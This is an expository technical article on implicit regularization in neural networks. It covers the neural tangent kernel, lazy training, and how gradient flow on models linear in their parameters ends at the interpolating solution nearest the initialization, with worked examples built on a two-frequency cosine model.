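# Implicit regularization of neural networks in the linear and neural tangent kernel regimes

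## Networks that are linear in their parameters but not in their inputs

Implicit regularization is the bias toward some equally good fits over others that comes from the training procedure itself, not from a penalty term added to the training objective. It matters most for neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than examples, so many parameter settings match the examples perfectly but can give very different outputs on any other input.

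In older statistical thinking, a model with more parameters than training examples should predict poorly. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, remarked on the apparent paradox that a reasonably large network can fit random labels and yet predict well after training on real data. The network's size can't explain the good predictions, because a network that can fit random labels can also match the real training labels and still predict poorly on new examples. The explanation may instead lie in the training procedure. Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, asked which of the many parameter settings with zero training error the training procedure reaches.

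Nobody has a complete account of implicit regularization for neural networks in general. There is an exact account for models whose output is linear in the parameters, even if it is nonlinear in the input, and very wide networks approximate such models under known conditions.

### The fitting problem

Write f(x, θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ at the input x. The training set holds n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target value yᵢ. The squared loss adds up the squared errors:

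L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts from initial parameters θ₀, usually random, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. As the steps become infinitely small, the sequence of steps turns into a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), with θ(0) = θ₀

where ∇L is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Theorists like gradient flow because it removes the step size from the analysis, and gradient descent with small steps follows it closely.

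An interpolating solution is a parameter setting, or the function it produces, for which f(xᵢ, θ) = yᵢ on every training example, so the squared loss is zero. With more parameters than examples, there are usually infinitely many interpolating solutions. The loss is the same at all of them, so which one training reaches depends on the path it takes from θ₀.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) formalized this in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*. They start with methods that take any data set and return minimizers of the loss, and define an implicit regularization as a mapping from such methods to gradient flows, one for each starting point. In linear regression, for instance, the method that chooses the zero-loss point closest to θ₀ maps to the gradient flow that starts at θ₀.

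### Linear in what?

A model f(x, θ) can be linear in its input x, its parameters θ, both, or neither. Linear regression, f(x, θ) = θ · x, is linear in both. A polynomial such as θ₁x + θ₂x² is linear only in its parameters. Doubling θ₁ and θ₂ doubles the output, while doubling x does not. Any weighted sum of fixed functions of the input (its features) is also linear in its weights, however nonlinear those functions are in x. A standard network with a hidden layer is linear in neither its inputs nor its parameters. Even in a network with a single hidden neuron, a tanh(wx), both w and x are inside the tanh.

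Deep linear networks multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, and the literature classifies them inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues list them among models linear in both parameters and inputs. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) correctly describes them as linear in their inputs but not in their parameters. For example, in the smallest such model, f = uvx with two weights u and v, doubling both weights quadruples the output, so the model is not linear in its parameters. It represents the same functions as linear regression, but Woodworth and colleagues stress that the change of parametrization is crucial to which solution training reaches.

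A small model that is linear in its parameters only, and simple enough to solve by hand, is

f(x) = θ₁ cos x + (θ₂/2) cos 3x

It has two parameters and combines a slow wave with a wave three times as fast. Suppose there is a single training example, x = 0 with target y = 1. Both cosines equal 1 at x = 0, so a pair of parameters fits the example exactly when

θ₁ + θ₂/2 = 1

That is the equation of a straight line in the plane of parameters, and each of its infinitely many points is an interpolating solution. The pair (1, 0) gives cos x, (0, 2) gives cos 3x, and (3, −4) gives 3 cos x − 2 cos 3x. All three functions equal 1 at x = 0, but at x = π/3 they equal 0.5, −1 and 3.5. Any two interpolating solutions differ by a multiple of cos x − cos 3x, which is zero at the training point, so the training example does not determine that multiple.

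### The linearized network and the neural tangent kernel

An ordinary network is not linear in its parameters, but near its starting point it almost is, in the same way that a smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification. A first-order Taylor expansion of the output around θ₀ gives the linearized network:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x, θ₀) lists the derivatives of the output at x with respect to each parameter, all at the starting point. It stays fixed during training and plays the part of a feature vector. (Strictly, the model is affine in θ, because of the constant term f(x, θ₀).) For the single neuron a tanh(wx) with starting weights a₀ and w₀, the expansion works out to

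f_lin = a tanh(w₀x) + (w − w₀) a₀x (1 − tanh²(w₀x))

Both a and w now enter linearly, but x is still inside the tanh. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) point out in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that, in general, linearizing a neural network does not usually give a linear neural network, because the linearized model's features depend nonlinearly on the input.

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot and colleagues introduced, is the inner product of two of these feature vectors:

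k(x, x') = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x', θ₀)

The kernel k(x, x') measures how strongly a training step that raises the output at x' also changes the output at x. If k(x, x') is zero, training on one of the two inputs does not change the output at the other.

The kernel makes it possible to follow training without following the parameters. For the linearized network under the squared loss, gradient flow reads

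dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, t) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀)

where f(x, t) is the output at time t. Since the output changes only through θ, its rate of change at any input x is ∇f(x, θ₀) · dθ/dt. Substituting the line above gives

∂f(x, t)/∂t = −Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ, t) − yᵢ)

The parameters no longer appear. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that this is a closed system, because the current outputs and the kernel determine all later outputs. For another differentiable loss, the derivative of that loss with respect to the output at xᵢ replaces the error f(xᵢ, t) − yᵢ.

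With the squared loss the equation also has an explicit solution. Collect the kernel values between training inputs in an n × n matrix K, the training outputs at time t in a vector f(X, t), and the targets in a vector Y. The vector of errors then obeys a linear differential equation with matrix −K, so it equals e^(−Kt) times the initial errors. An error pattern along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). If K is invertible, Lee and colleagues' formula for the output at an arbitrary input is, up to notation,

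f(x, t) = f(x, 0) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (Y − f(X, 0))

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. As t grows the exponential dies away, and the output settles at f(x, 0) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (Y − f(X, 0)). So one can compute the trained function at any moment without running gradient descent at all. The formula also contains the initial output, and the trained function therefore inherits something from the random start. The parameters behind this limit are the interpolating solution closest to θ₀.

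In the two-frequency example the feature vector is (cos x, ½ cos 3x) and the kernel is

k(x, x') = cos x cos x' + ¼ cos 3x cos 3x'

The model is linear in its parameters, so it equals its own linearization and its kernel never changes. With one training point at 0, K is the number k(0, 0) = 5/4, and the error shrinks as e^(−5t/4) whatever the starting parameters. The function changes everywhere in proportion to k(x, 0) = cos x + ¼ cos 3x, so the coefficients of cos x and cos 3x always change in a ratio of four to one.

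*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that the linearized flow cannot fit arbitrary labels if the kernel matrix K is singular. In the example, K can be singular even with as many parameters as data points. Both cosines change sign between x = 0 and x = π, so f(π) = −f(0) for every choice of parameters. No choice can therefore fit a training set with label 1 at both points, and the 2 × 2 kernel matrix for those points is singular.

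### When a wide network stays close to its linearization

A first-order expansion of a real network is only reliable near θ₀, and training may move the parameters too far from θ₀ before the network fits the data. If the parameters stay close enough until the data is fit, and the NTK barely changes during training, the network is in the linear regime (also called the NTK, kernel or lazy regime). The known conditions for this involve the scaling of the weights, the width of the network and the loss.

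The role of scaling is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x, θ) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ tanh(wⱼx)

The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√m, so each neuron contributes a term of order 1/m to the kernel, and there are m such terms. The kernel is therefore an average over random neurons, and by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as m grows. Training has to change the output by an amount of order 1. Moving each neuron by about 1/√m is enough, because the m resulting changes in the output, each of order 1/m, add up to order 1. Such small movements hardly change the terms of the kernel, so the kernel hardly changes either.

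Large width alone is not enough for this argument, which fails if the prefactor is 1/m instead of 1/√m. Each neuron then has so little influence on the output that it must move by an amount of order 1 to fit the data, which changes its contribution to the kernel.

Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks of any depth, with a factor of 1/√(width) in front of each layer's weights. They proved that as the hidden layers grow to infinite width one after another, the kernel at initialization converges to a deterministic function that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. Under the squared loss, the kernel in this limit also stays constant during training over any fixed time. In their experiments on networks of depth four with inputs on a circle, 200 steps of gradient descent visibly inflated the kernel at width 500 and left it almost unchanged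 at width 10,000.

Lee and colleagues also compared the network with its linearization throughout training. For hidden layers of equal width n, with high probability over the random start, the two outputs at any given input in the unit ball never differ by more than order 1/√n. The theorem assumes the squared loss, distinct training inputs, an infinite-width kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is positive, and a learning rate below an explicit threshold. The activation function must also have a Lipschitz derivative (so the derivative can't jump), which excludes the popular ReLU, max(0, z). This seems to be a limitation of the proof, because ReLU networks behaved the same way in their experiments. In one of them, a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 learned from 256 examples to distinguish two classes of images, and its outputs, individual weights and losses all stayed close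 to the linearized predictions. A residual network with 1,024 channels tracked its linearization while learning from all 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The gap grew with the size of the data set and shrank with width.

Proofs that give explicit widths require much wider networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a complete computer-checked proof for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth bounded activation and frozen biases. If the network is wide enough, the squared training error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel matrix. For 16 training points in eight dimensions, the proof requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons. The required width grows roughly as (n/λ₀)⁴, where n is the number of training examples, and λ₀ was only about 0.05 to 0.09 in Zhu's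 test cases. This width guarantees the result, but the experiments at width 2,048 suggest that the same behaviour can begin in far narrower networks. The theorem therefore establishes that the linear regime exists but gives little guidance on where it begins in practice.

Chizat and colleagues argued that width is only one way of getting there, and that the underlying cause is scale. Their criterion for the squared loss is that

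κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

should be much smaller than 1. Here ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ is the distance from the initial output to the target, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A small κ means that a step which removes a large fraction of the loss changes the first derivatives by only a small fraction. Now multiply the model's output by a constant α. Both derivatives grow by the factor α, so their ratio in the formula falls as 1/α. If the initial output is zero, κ falls in the same way, and a model of any width becomes lazy once α is large enough. A standard way to make the initial output zero is to duplicate every neuron and give the copy the opposite output weight.

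For wide networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues' estimate of κ goes to zero with the 1/√m prefactor but not with 1/m, consistent with the argument above. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on scale in finite networks, where a larger output scale tends to linearize training and a smaller one promotes learning new features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the lazy and feature-learning ("rich") regimes as two ends of a continuum. Convolutional networks that perform well on images seem to train at some distance from the lazy end.

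The remaining condition is that the training loss reaches its minimum at finite outputs. The squared loss does so at f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. The cross-entropy loss, standard in classification, has no such minimum when each label puts all its probability on one class, because raising the output for the correct class always lowers the loss. The outputs then grow without bound, and the parameters eventually move away from θ₀, however wide the network is. Zhang and colleagues (2019) exclude this case from their results for that reason. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear regime holds if the loss includes a penalty on the distance from θ₀, or if the targets give every class positive probability.

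### Frequencies and the kernel norm

The kernel also determines a way of measuring functions, which is easiest to understand in terms of frequencies. A Fourier component of a function is the part that oscillates at one frequency, such as cos 3x multiplied by an amplitude. A reasonably well-behaved function on an interval is a sum of these components, with its broad shape in the low frequencies and its fine detail in the high ones. For inputs on a sphere, spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines, and *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) describes their degree as playing the role of an integer frequency.

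A kernel has its own set of building blocks, which may or may not be waves. An eigenfunction φ of k is a function that averaging against the kernel only rescales:

∫ k(x, x') φ(x') dx' = λ φ(x)

This is the same idea as an eigenvector of a matrix, with the integral in place of the sum. Because the NTK is an inner product of features, its eigenvalues λ are never negative. Mercer's theorem, from 1909, states that a continuous kernel of this kind on a bounded domain (strictly, a compact one) is a sum over its eigenfunctions:

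k(x, x') = Σⱼ λⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x')

The φⱼ are orthogonal and have length 1, meaning ∫ φⱼ(x)² dx = 1. The larger λⱼ is, the more φⱼ contributes to the kernel.

To measure a function g, first find how much of each eigenfunction it contains, cⱼ = ∫ g(x) φⱼ(x) dx, and then weight each amount by the inverse of the eigenvalue:

‖g‖ₖ² = Σⱼ cⱼ² / λⱼ

This is the kernel norm, which is large for functions built from eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues λⱼ. If g has a nonzero component along an eigenfunction with λⱼ = 0, the norm is infinite. The functions with a finite norm make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

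In the two-frequency example the eigenfunctions are themselves Fourier components. On the interval from −π to π, the integral of cos² x is π, as is the integral of cos² 3x, and the integral of cos x cos 3x is zero. The normalized eigenfunctions are therefore cos x/√π, with eigenvalue π, and cos 3x/√π, with eigenvalue π/4. All other waves have eigenvalue zero: no choice of θ₁ and θ₂ can produce cos 2x, for example, so it lies outside the function space. For g(x) = a cos x + b cos 3x the formula gives

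‖g‖ₖ² = a² + 4b²

so the squared norm charges four times as much for the fast wave as for the slow one at the same amplitude, and the norm itself twice as much. The factor ½ in front of cos 3x in the model is the source of this penalty. By this measure cos x has norm 1, cos 3x has norm 2 and 3 cos x − 2 cos 3x has norm 5, although all three pass exactly through the training point.

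## The nearest solution in parameter space

In the two-frequency example, the interpolating solutions form the line θ₁ + θ₂/2 = 1, and gradient flow ends at the point on that line closest to the initialization θ₀. For every model that is linear in its parameters, gradient flow likewise ends at the interpolating solution that minimizes the Euclidean distance ‖θ − θ₀‖.

This is well known for linear regression with the squared loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a short argument that covers a class of losses. Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved it for linearized networks and noted that earlier papers already contain this result, explicitly or implicitly.

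### The theorem and its proof

Take a linearized network with p parameters and n training examples, where p > n. Let J be the matrix whose n rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀) at the training inputs. The outputs on the training set are then

f(X, θ) = f(X, θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀)

Suppose that J has full rank, so that no row is a linear combination of the others. Suppose also that the loss is a continuously differentiable function of the training outputs, that it is zero when they equal the targets Y and larger everywhere else, and that its gradient vanishes only at Y. Then gradient flow from θ₀ converges, and its limit θ∞ is the unique solution of

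minimize ‖θ − θ₀‖ subject to f(X, θ) = Y

The proof begins with the direction in which the parameters move. By the chain rule,

dθ/dt = −Jᵀ g(t)

where g(t) holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the n training outputs. For the squared loss, g(t) is just the vector of errors. The velocity is therefore always a weighted sum of the rows of J. The weights change during training but the rows do not, so the parameters stay in the set of points that θ₀ plus some combination of the training gradients can reach. This set has only n dimensions, however many parameters the network has.

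The interpolating solutions are the points θ where J(θ − θ₀) = Y − f(X, θ₀). These are n linear equations in p unknowns, and their solutions form an affine subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue) of dimension p − n. The difference v between any two solutions satisfies Jv = 0, so v is orthogonal to every training gradient. The solution set is therefore perpendicular to every direction in which training can move the parameters.

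Now let θ∞ be the interpolating solution that gradient flow reaches. Any other interpolating solution is θ∞ + v for some nonzero v with Jv = 0. Since θ∞ − θ₀ is a combination of training gradients, it is perpendicular to v, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θ∞ + v − θ₀‖² = ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖² + ‖v‖²

Every other solution is therefore farther from the start. In geometric terms, θ∞ is the orthogonal projection of θ₀ onto the solution set.

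It remains to show that gradient flow reaches an interpolating solution at all. For the squared loss this follows from the explicit solution in the previous section: the errors decay as e^(−Kt), and the kernel matrix K = JJᵀ is invertible when J has full rank. For other losses, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters. The loss can't fall below zero, so the squared speed has a finite integral over all time, and the speed must die out. Since J has full rank, Jᵀg(t) can only go to zero if g(t) does, and then the outputs approach the targets. (Strictly, this step also needs the outputs to stay bounded. They do for losses such as the squared error, which grow without limit as the outputs move away from the targets and never rise along the flow.)

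*From Approximation to Emergence* assumes convergence in its minimum-norm lemma, which separates whether training converges from which solution it reaches. This is useful for nonlinear models, where proving that training fits the data can be much harder than describing the solution.

### The closed formula

Since θ∞ − θ₀ is a combination of training gradients, it has the form Jᵀc for some vector c of n numbers. Putting this into the interpolation equations gives Kc = Y − f(X, θ₀), and hence

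θ∞ = θ₀ + Jᵀ K⁻¹ (Y − f(X, θ₀))

Inserting θ∞ into the linearized network gives back the limiting output from the previous section. The squared distance from initialization is

‖θ∞ − θ₀‖² = (Y − f(X, θ₀))ᵀ K⁻¹ (Y − f(X, θ₀))

An initial error of size e along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ contributes e²/λ to this sum. Error patterns with small λ, which training on the squared loss removes slowly, therefore also require the parameters to move far.

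The formula also holds with infinitely many parameters. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*, proved this for the squared loss, with the parameter vector replaced by an element of any separable Hilbert space. Instead of full rank, their proof requires that the operator JJᵀ can produce every vector of training outputs.

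Gradient flow reaches θ∞ with no penalty in the loss, but one can also reach it by adding an explicit penalty and gradually removing it. Minimizing the squared loss plus (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where λ sets the penalty's strength, balances fitting the data against staying near θ₀. As λ shrinks to zero, the minimizer approaches θ∞. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this for θ₀ = 0, where the method is ridge regression, and calls the penalty an explicit proxy for the implicit bias.

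### The two-frequency example from zero

In the two-frequency example J has the single row (1, ½), the values of the two features at x = 0. The kernel matrix is the number 5/4, as before. Starting from θ₀ = (0, 0), the initial output is zero and the error to remove is 1, so

θ∞ = (1, ½) · (4/5) · 1 = (0.8, 0.4)

The trained function is 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x, because the model halves θ₂. It equals 1 at the training point, and the squared distance is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8. The three interpolating solutions from the previous section are all farther away, with squared distances of 1 for (1, 0), 4 for (0, 2) and 25 for (3, −4).

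One can also find the answer without the formula. Training starts at the origin and moves the parameters only along the direction (1, ½), so the quantity θ₁ − 2θ₂, which measures position in the perpendicular direction, stays at zero. The only point with θ₁ = 2θ₂ that also satisfies θ₁ + θ₂/2 = 1 is (0.8, 0.4).

Starting gradient flow from (1, 1) instead gives a different function. The initial output at x = 0 is 1.5, which is too high, and θ₁ − 2θ₂ stays at −1 throughout training. Gradient flow ends at (0.6, 0.8), which is the function 0.6 cos x + 0.4 cos 3x. The training example is the same as before, but the coefficient of cos 3x is twice as large because of the different starting point.

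### What each premise does

In a linear model, the gradients of the training outputs with respect to the parameters are constant. In a nonlinear model, these gradients can change direction as the parameters move, so training need not end at the solution nearest the starting point. For example, take the model f = uvx with one training example, x = 1, y = 1. Its interpolating solutions form the curve uv = 1. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so from (2, 0) it ends near (2.058, 0.486), at a distance of 0.489. The nearest solution is near (2.107, 0.475), at a distance of 0.487.

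The two distances are close here, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved a general bound on their ratio. Let α and β be lower and upper bounds on the singular values of J throughout a ball around θ₀, so that β limits how much the training outputs can change per unit of parameter movement. If the initial error has size E, any interpolating solution in the ball must be at least E/β from θ₀. They showed that gradient descent with small enough steps fits the data after moving at most E/α, provided that J varies little enough inside the ball. The endpoint is therefore at most β/α times as far from θ₀ as the nearest solution. This bound is loose for an exactly linear model, where the ratio is 1 whatever α and β are. It also gets weaker with more data, because adding examples can only lower the smallest singular value and raise the largest.

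If J has full rank, an interpolating solution exists for every choice of targets. The previous section gave a case where J lacks full rank, with training inputs 0 and π and label 1 at both. From (0, 0), the gradients from the two examples cancel and the parameters never move. If the labels are 1 and −1 instead, J still lacks full rank, but the second example imposes the same condition as the first, and gradient flow again ends at (0.8, 0.4). The nearest-solution property therefore does not require full rank. Gunasekar and colleagues assume only that some parameter setting fits the data.

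The theorem is informative when there are more parameters than examples. If p = n and J has full rank, there is exactly one interpolating solution, so it is trivially the nearest. If p < n, the n rows of J can't be linearly independent, so for most targets no parameter setting fits every example.

Without a loss minimum at finite outputs, which the usual cross-entropy loss lacks, the parameters have no finite limit to project onto.

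The steps, however, need not be infinitely small. Every step of ordinary gradient descent is a combination of the rows of J, whatever its size, so only convergence remains to be shown. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent converges to the same nearest solution for a linearized network with a full-rank J, a convex loss and a learning rate below an explicit threshold. Steps computed from a random subset of the examples also stay in the span of the rows of J, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that stochastic gradient descent on a linear model searches a space of at most n dimensions. Some other optimizers leave that space, and the theorem then fails.

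### The same endpoint for every regression loss

The minimization problem does not involve the loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore concluded that, from a given starting point, all losses in their class lead to the same trained function. The class includes the average of |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|^q for any q greater than 1. They called the result surprising, because different losses send the parameters along different paths.

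The paths differ because the loss determines the weights g(t). Suppose two training examples have errors of 1 and 0.1. Their gradients are weighted 10 to 1 in the velocity under the squared loss and 1,000 to 1 under a fourth-power loss, so the parameters start moving in different directions. But both paths stay in the n-dimensional set of points reachable from θ₀. That set is perpendicular to the solution set and meets it at a single point, so the path must end at that point under any loss that drives the errors to zero.

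In the two-frequency example there is only one training gradient, so the path is the same straight segment for every loss and only the speed along it differs. With the loss |error|^q / q and a start at zero, reducing the error from 1 to 0.01 takes about 1.4 units of time for q = 1.5, about 3.7 for q = 2 and about 4,000 for q = 4, because high powers have very small gradients near the solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a power above 2 early in training, when errors are large, and a power between 1 and 2 near convergence. In the linear regime, this switch changes the training time but not the result.

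They also tested the prediction on an actual network with one input, two hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons each and one output. They trained it by full gradient descent on four points sampled from sin 4x on the interval from −1 to 1, once with the squared loss and once with the fourth-power loss, starting from the same initial parameters. The two trained functions overlapped very well at the four training points and at 500 test points. The agreement at the test points is the informative result, since any two functions that fit the data agree at the training points. The test is small, with one target function and a network that is very wide for four examples, so the linearized network should describe it well. The test doesn't establish how narrow a network can be before the choice of loss starts to matter.

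### Rescaling a feature changes the function

The distance that gradient flow minimizes is a distance between parameter vectors, and the same family of functions can have many parameterizations. Suppose that the two-frequency model has 2θ₂ in place of θ₂/2:

f(x) = θ₁ cos x + 2θ₂ cos 3x

This model can produce the same functions as before and is still linear in its parameters. The training example is still x = 0, y = 1, but J is now (1, 2) and K is 5, so gradient flow from zero ends at (1, 2)/5 = (0.2, 0.4). These parameters give the function 0.2 cos x + 0.8 cos 3x, in which the fast wave now has four times the amplitude of the slow one.

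| Second feature | Trained parameters | Trained function | Squared distance | Output at x = π/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ cos 3x | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| cos 3x | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 cos x + 0.5 cos 3x | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 cos 3x | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 cos x + 0.8 cos 3x | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The theorem holds in all three rows, but it doesn't imply a preference for low frequencies or for functions that are simple in any other sense. If the model multiplies a wave by a factor s, producing that wave with amplitude c takes a parameter of size c/s, which adds c²/s² to the squared distance. Waves with a larger factor add less distance for the same amplitude, so the trained function contains more of them. In this example, the final amplitudes are proportional to s². Distances in different parameterizations are not comparable, so the last row's distance, the smallest in the table,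 doesn't make its function a better or simpler fit.

Rotating the parameter vector preserves all distances, so it doesn't change the trained function. Hogg and Villar (2021), in *Fitting very flexible models*, point out that when a least-squares fit has fewer parameters than data points, any invertible linear change of the features also leaves its predictions unchanged. The data determine the function in this case, and the parameters change to compensate. With more parameters than data points, the scale of the features helps determine which interpolating solution the fit selects.

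Hogg and Villar show how large the effect can be by fitting a sum of sines and cosines to 23 data points. They computed the smallest-norm interpolating solution directly, which is where gradient descent from zero would end. When all frequencies had equal weight and the number of parameters was very large, the fit spiked to pass through each point and stayed close to zero almost everywhere else. This happens because the sum of squared amplitudes of equally weighted waves is proportional to the mean square of the function, so the smallest-norm solution is the interpolating function with the smallest mean square. They then multiplied the features of frequency ω by 1/(1 + s²ω²), with s = 0.05, so that a high-frequency wave of a given amplitude added more to the norm. The fit became a smooth curve through the same points.

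Such a weighting helps only when it suits the target. In the original two-frequency model, if the true function is cos x, training on its value at x = 0 recovers 0.8 of its amplitude. If the true function is cos 3x, the training example is the same, so the fit is too. It then recovers only 0.2 of the true amplitude and includes 0.8 cos x, which is not part of the true function. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) generalizes this calculation to regularly spaced points. With heavy weights on low frequencies, the interpolating solution recovers the signal only if low frequencies can express it well, and otherwise loses much of it.

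Nonlinear changes of parameters can alter the rule itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* works through the case in which each coefficient is the square of a trainable parameter. Each coefficient then moves at a speed proportional to its current size, so small ones tend to stay small. If all coefficients start at the same tiny positive value, the limit is the nonnegative solution with the smallest sum of coefficients, rather than the smallest sum of squares. For the constraint θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1, that solution is (0, ½), which in the rescaled example is the pure fast wave cos 3x. This does not contradict the theorem, because the squared model is not linear in its trainable parameters.

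In a neural network, the architecture and the random initial weights set the factors, because they determine the gradients ∇f(x, θ₀) and therefore the size of each feature. Luo and colleagues studied how this affects training in a simplified model of a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input. They found that the same architecture trained on the same points can join them with straight segments (a linear spline), a smooth piecewise-cubic curve (a cubic spline), or a mixture of the two, depending on the distribution of the initial weights.

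## The nearest function to the initial output

The nearest-solution rule also has a version for functions. Let f₀ be the initial output, f₀(x) = f(x, θ₀). The output distance of a function h is ‖h − f₀‖ₖ, the kernel norm of its difference from the initial output. For a linearized network whose J has full rank, the trained output f∞ is the unique solution of

minimize ‖h − f₀‖ₖ subject to h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example

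In 2019 Zhang and colleagues gave a proof that the nearest-function problem and the nearest-parameter problem have the same solution. The nearest-function problem does not involve the parameters, so two linearized networks with the same kernel and the same initial output end at the same function, even if one has many more parameters than the other.

### Why the two distances agree

The kernel norm of a function g is the length of the shortest parameter change that produces g:

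‖g‖ₖ = min ‖v‖ over all v with ∇f(x, θ₀) · v = g(x) for every x

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, define the norm this way for networks of finite width. The first section defined it through the kernel's eigenvalues, as ‖g‖ₖ² = Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ. To see that the two definitions agree, take the p × p matrix

M = ∫ ∇f(x, θ₀) ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ dx

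and let uⱼ be its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions of length 1 in parameter space. Moving the parameters one unit along uⱼ changes the output by the function ∇f(x, θ₀) · uⱼ. Averaging this function against the kernel gives

∫ k(x, x') ∇f(x', θ₀) · uⱼ dx' = ∇f(x, θ₀) · M uⱼ = λⱼ ∇f(x, θ₀) · uⱼ

so it is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with the same eigenvalue λⱼ that uⱼ has for M. Its squared length is uⱼᵀ M uⱼ = λⱼ, so it equals √λⱼ φⱼ(x), where φⱼ has length 1. To produce cⱼφⱼ, the parameters must therefore move a distance of cⱼ/√λⱼ along uⱼ. The directions are perpendicular, so the squares add up to Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ.

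Some directions may have eigenvalue zero. Moving along them makes v longer without changing the output at any input, which is why the definition uses the shortest change. ReLU networks always have such directions. For example, in a single neuron a max(0, wx), raising a by a small percentage and lowering w by the same percentage leaves the output unchanged to first order.

The equality of the two problems now follows in a few steps. Suppose that h fits the data and has a finite output distance. The shortest parameter change that produces h − f₀ has length ‖h − f₀‖ₖ, and it leads from θ₀ to an interpolating solution. By the projection argument of the previous section, no interpolating solution is closer to θ₀ than θ∞, so

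‖h − f₀‖ₖ ≥ ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖

The parameter change θ∞ − θ₀ produces the trained function f∞, so the output distance of f∞ is at most ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖. Therefore, no function that fits the data is closer to f₀ than f∞. Setting h = f∞ shows that its output distance equals ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖. If another h were equally close, it would give a second interpolating solution at the minimum distance, but there is only one.

In the two-frequency example, training from zero ends at the parameters (0.8, 0.4), whose squared length is 0.8. The trained function is 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x. The kernel gives cos x a weight of 1 and cos 3x a weight of ¼, so the squared kernel norm is

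0.64/1 + 0.04/(1/4) = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8

The equality also holds when a feature is rescaled. If the second feature is 2 cos 3x, the kernel's weight on cos 3x is 4. The trained function 0.2 cos x + 0.8 cos 3x then has squared norm 0.04/1 + 0.64/4 = 0.2, as in the table in the previous section.

### A difference, not a size

The kernel norm in this rule measures how much training changes the function. It measures the size of the trained function itself only when the initial output is zero.

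Start the two-frequency example from θ₀ = (0, 1) instead. The initial output is 0.5 cos 3x, which equals 0.5 at the training point, so training has to add another 0.5 there. The shortest way to do so is to move the parameters by (0.4, 0.2), to (0.4, 1.2), and the trained function is

0.4 cos x + 0.6 cos 3x

The function 0.4 cos x + 0.6 cos 3x has squared kernel norm 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 1.6, twice the 0.8 of 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x, which training reaches from zero. But it is the function nearest to the initial output among those that fit the data. Its squared distance from the initial output in the kernel norm is 0.16 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the function reached from zero.

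From θ₀ = (0, 2), the initial output is cos 3x, which already equals the target value of 1 at x = 0. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero, and training leaves the output unchanged. The squared norm of cos 3x is 4, five times the smallest possible for a function that fits the data. The kernel norm penalizes the higher-frequency wave more, but this penalty applies only to the change made by training, which is zero here.

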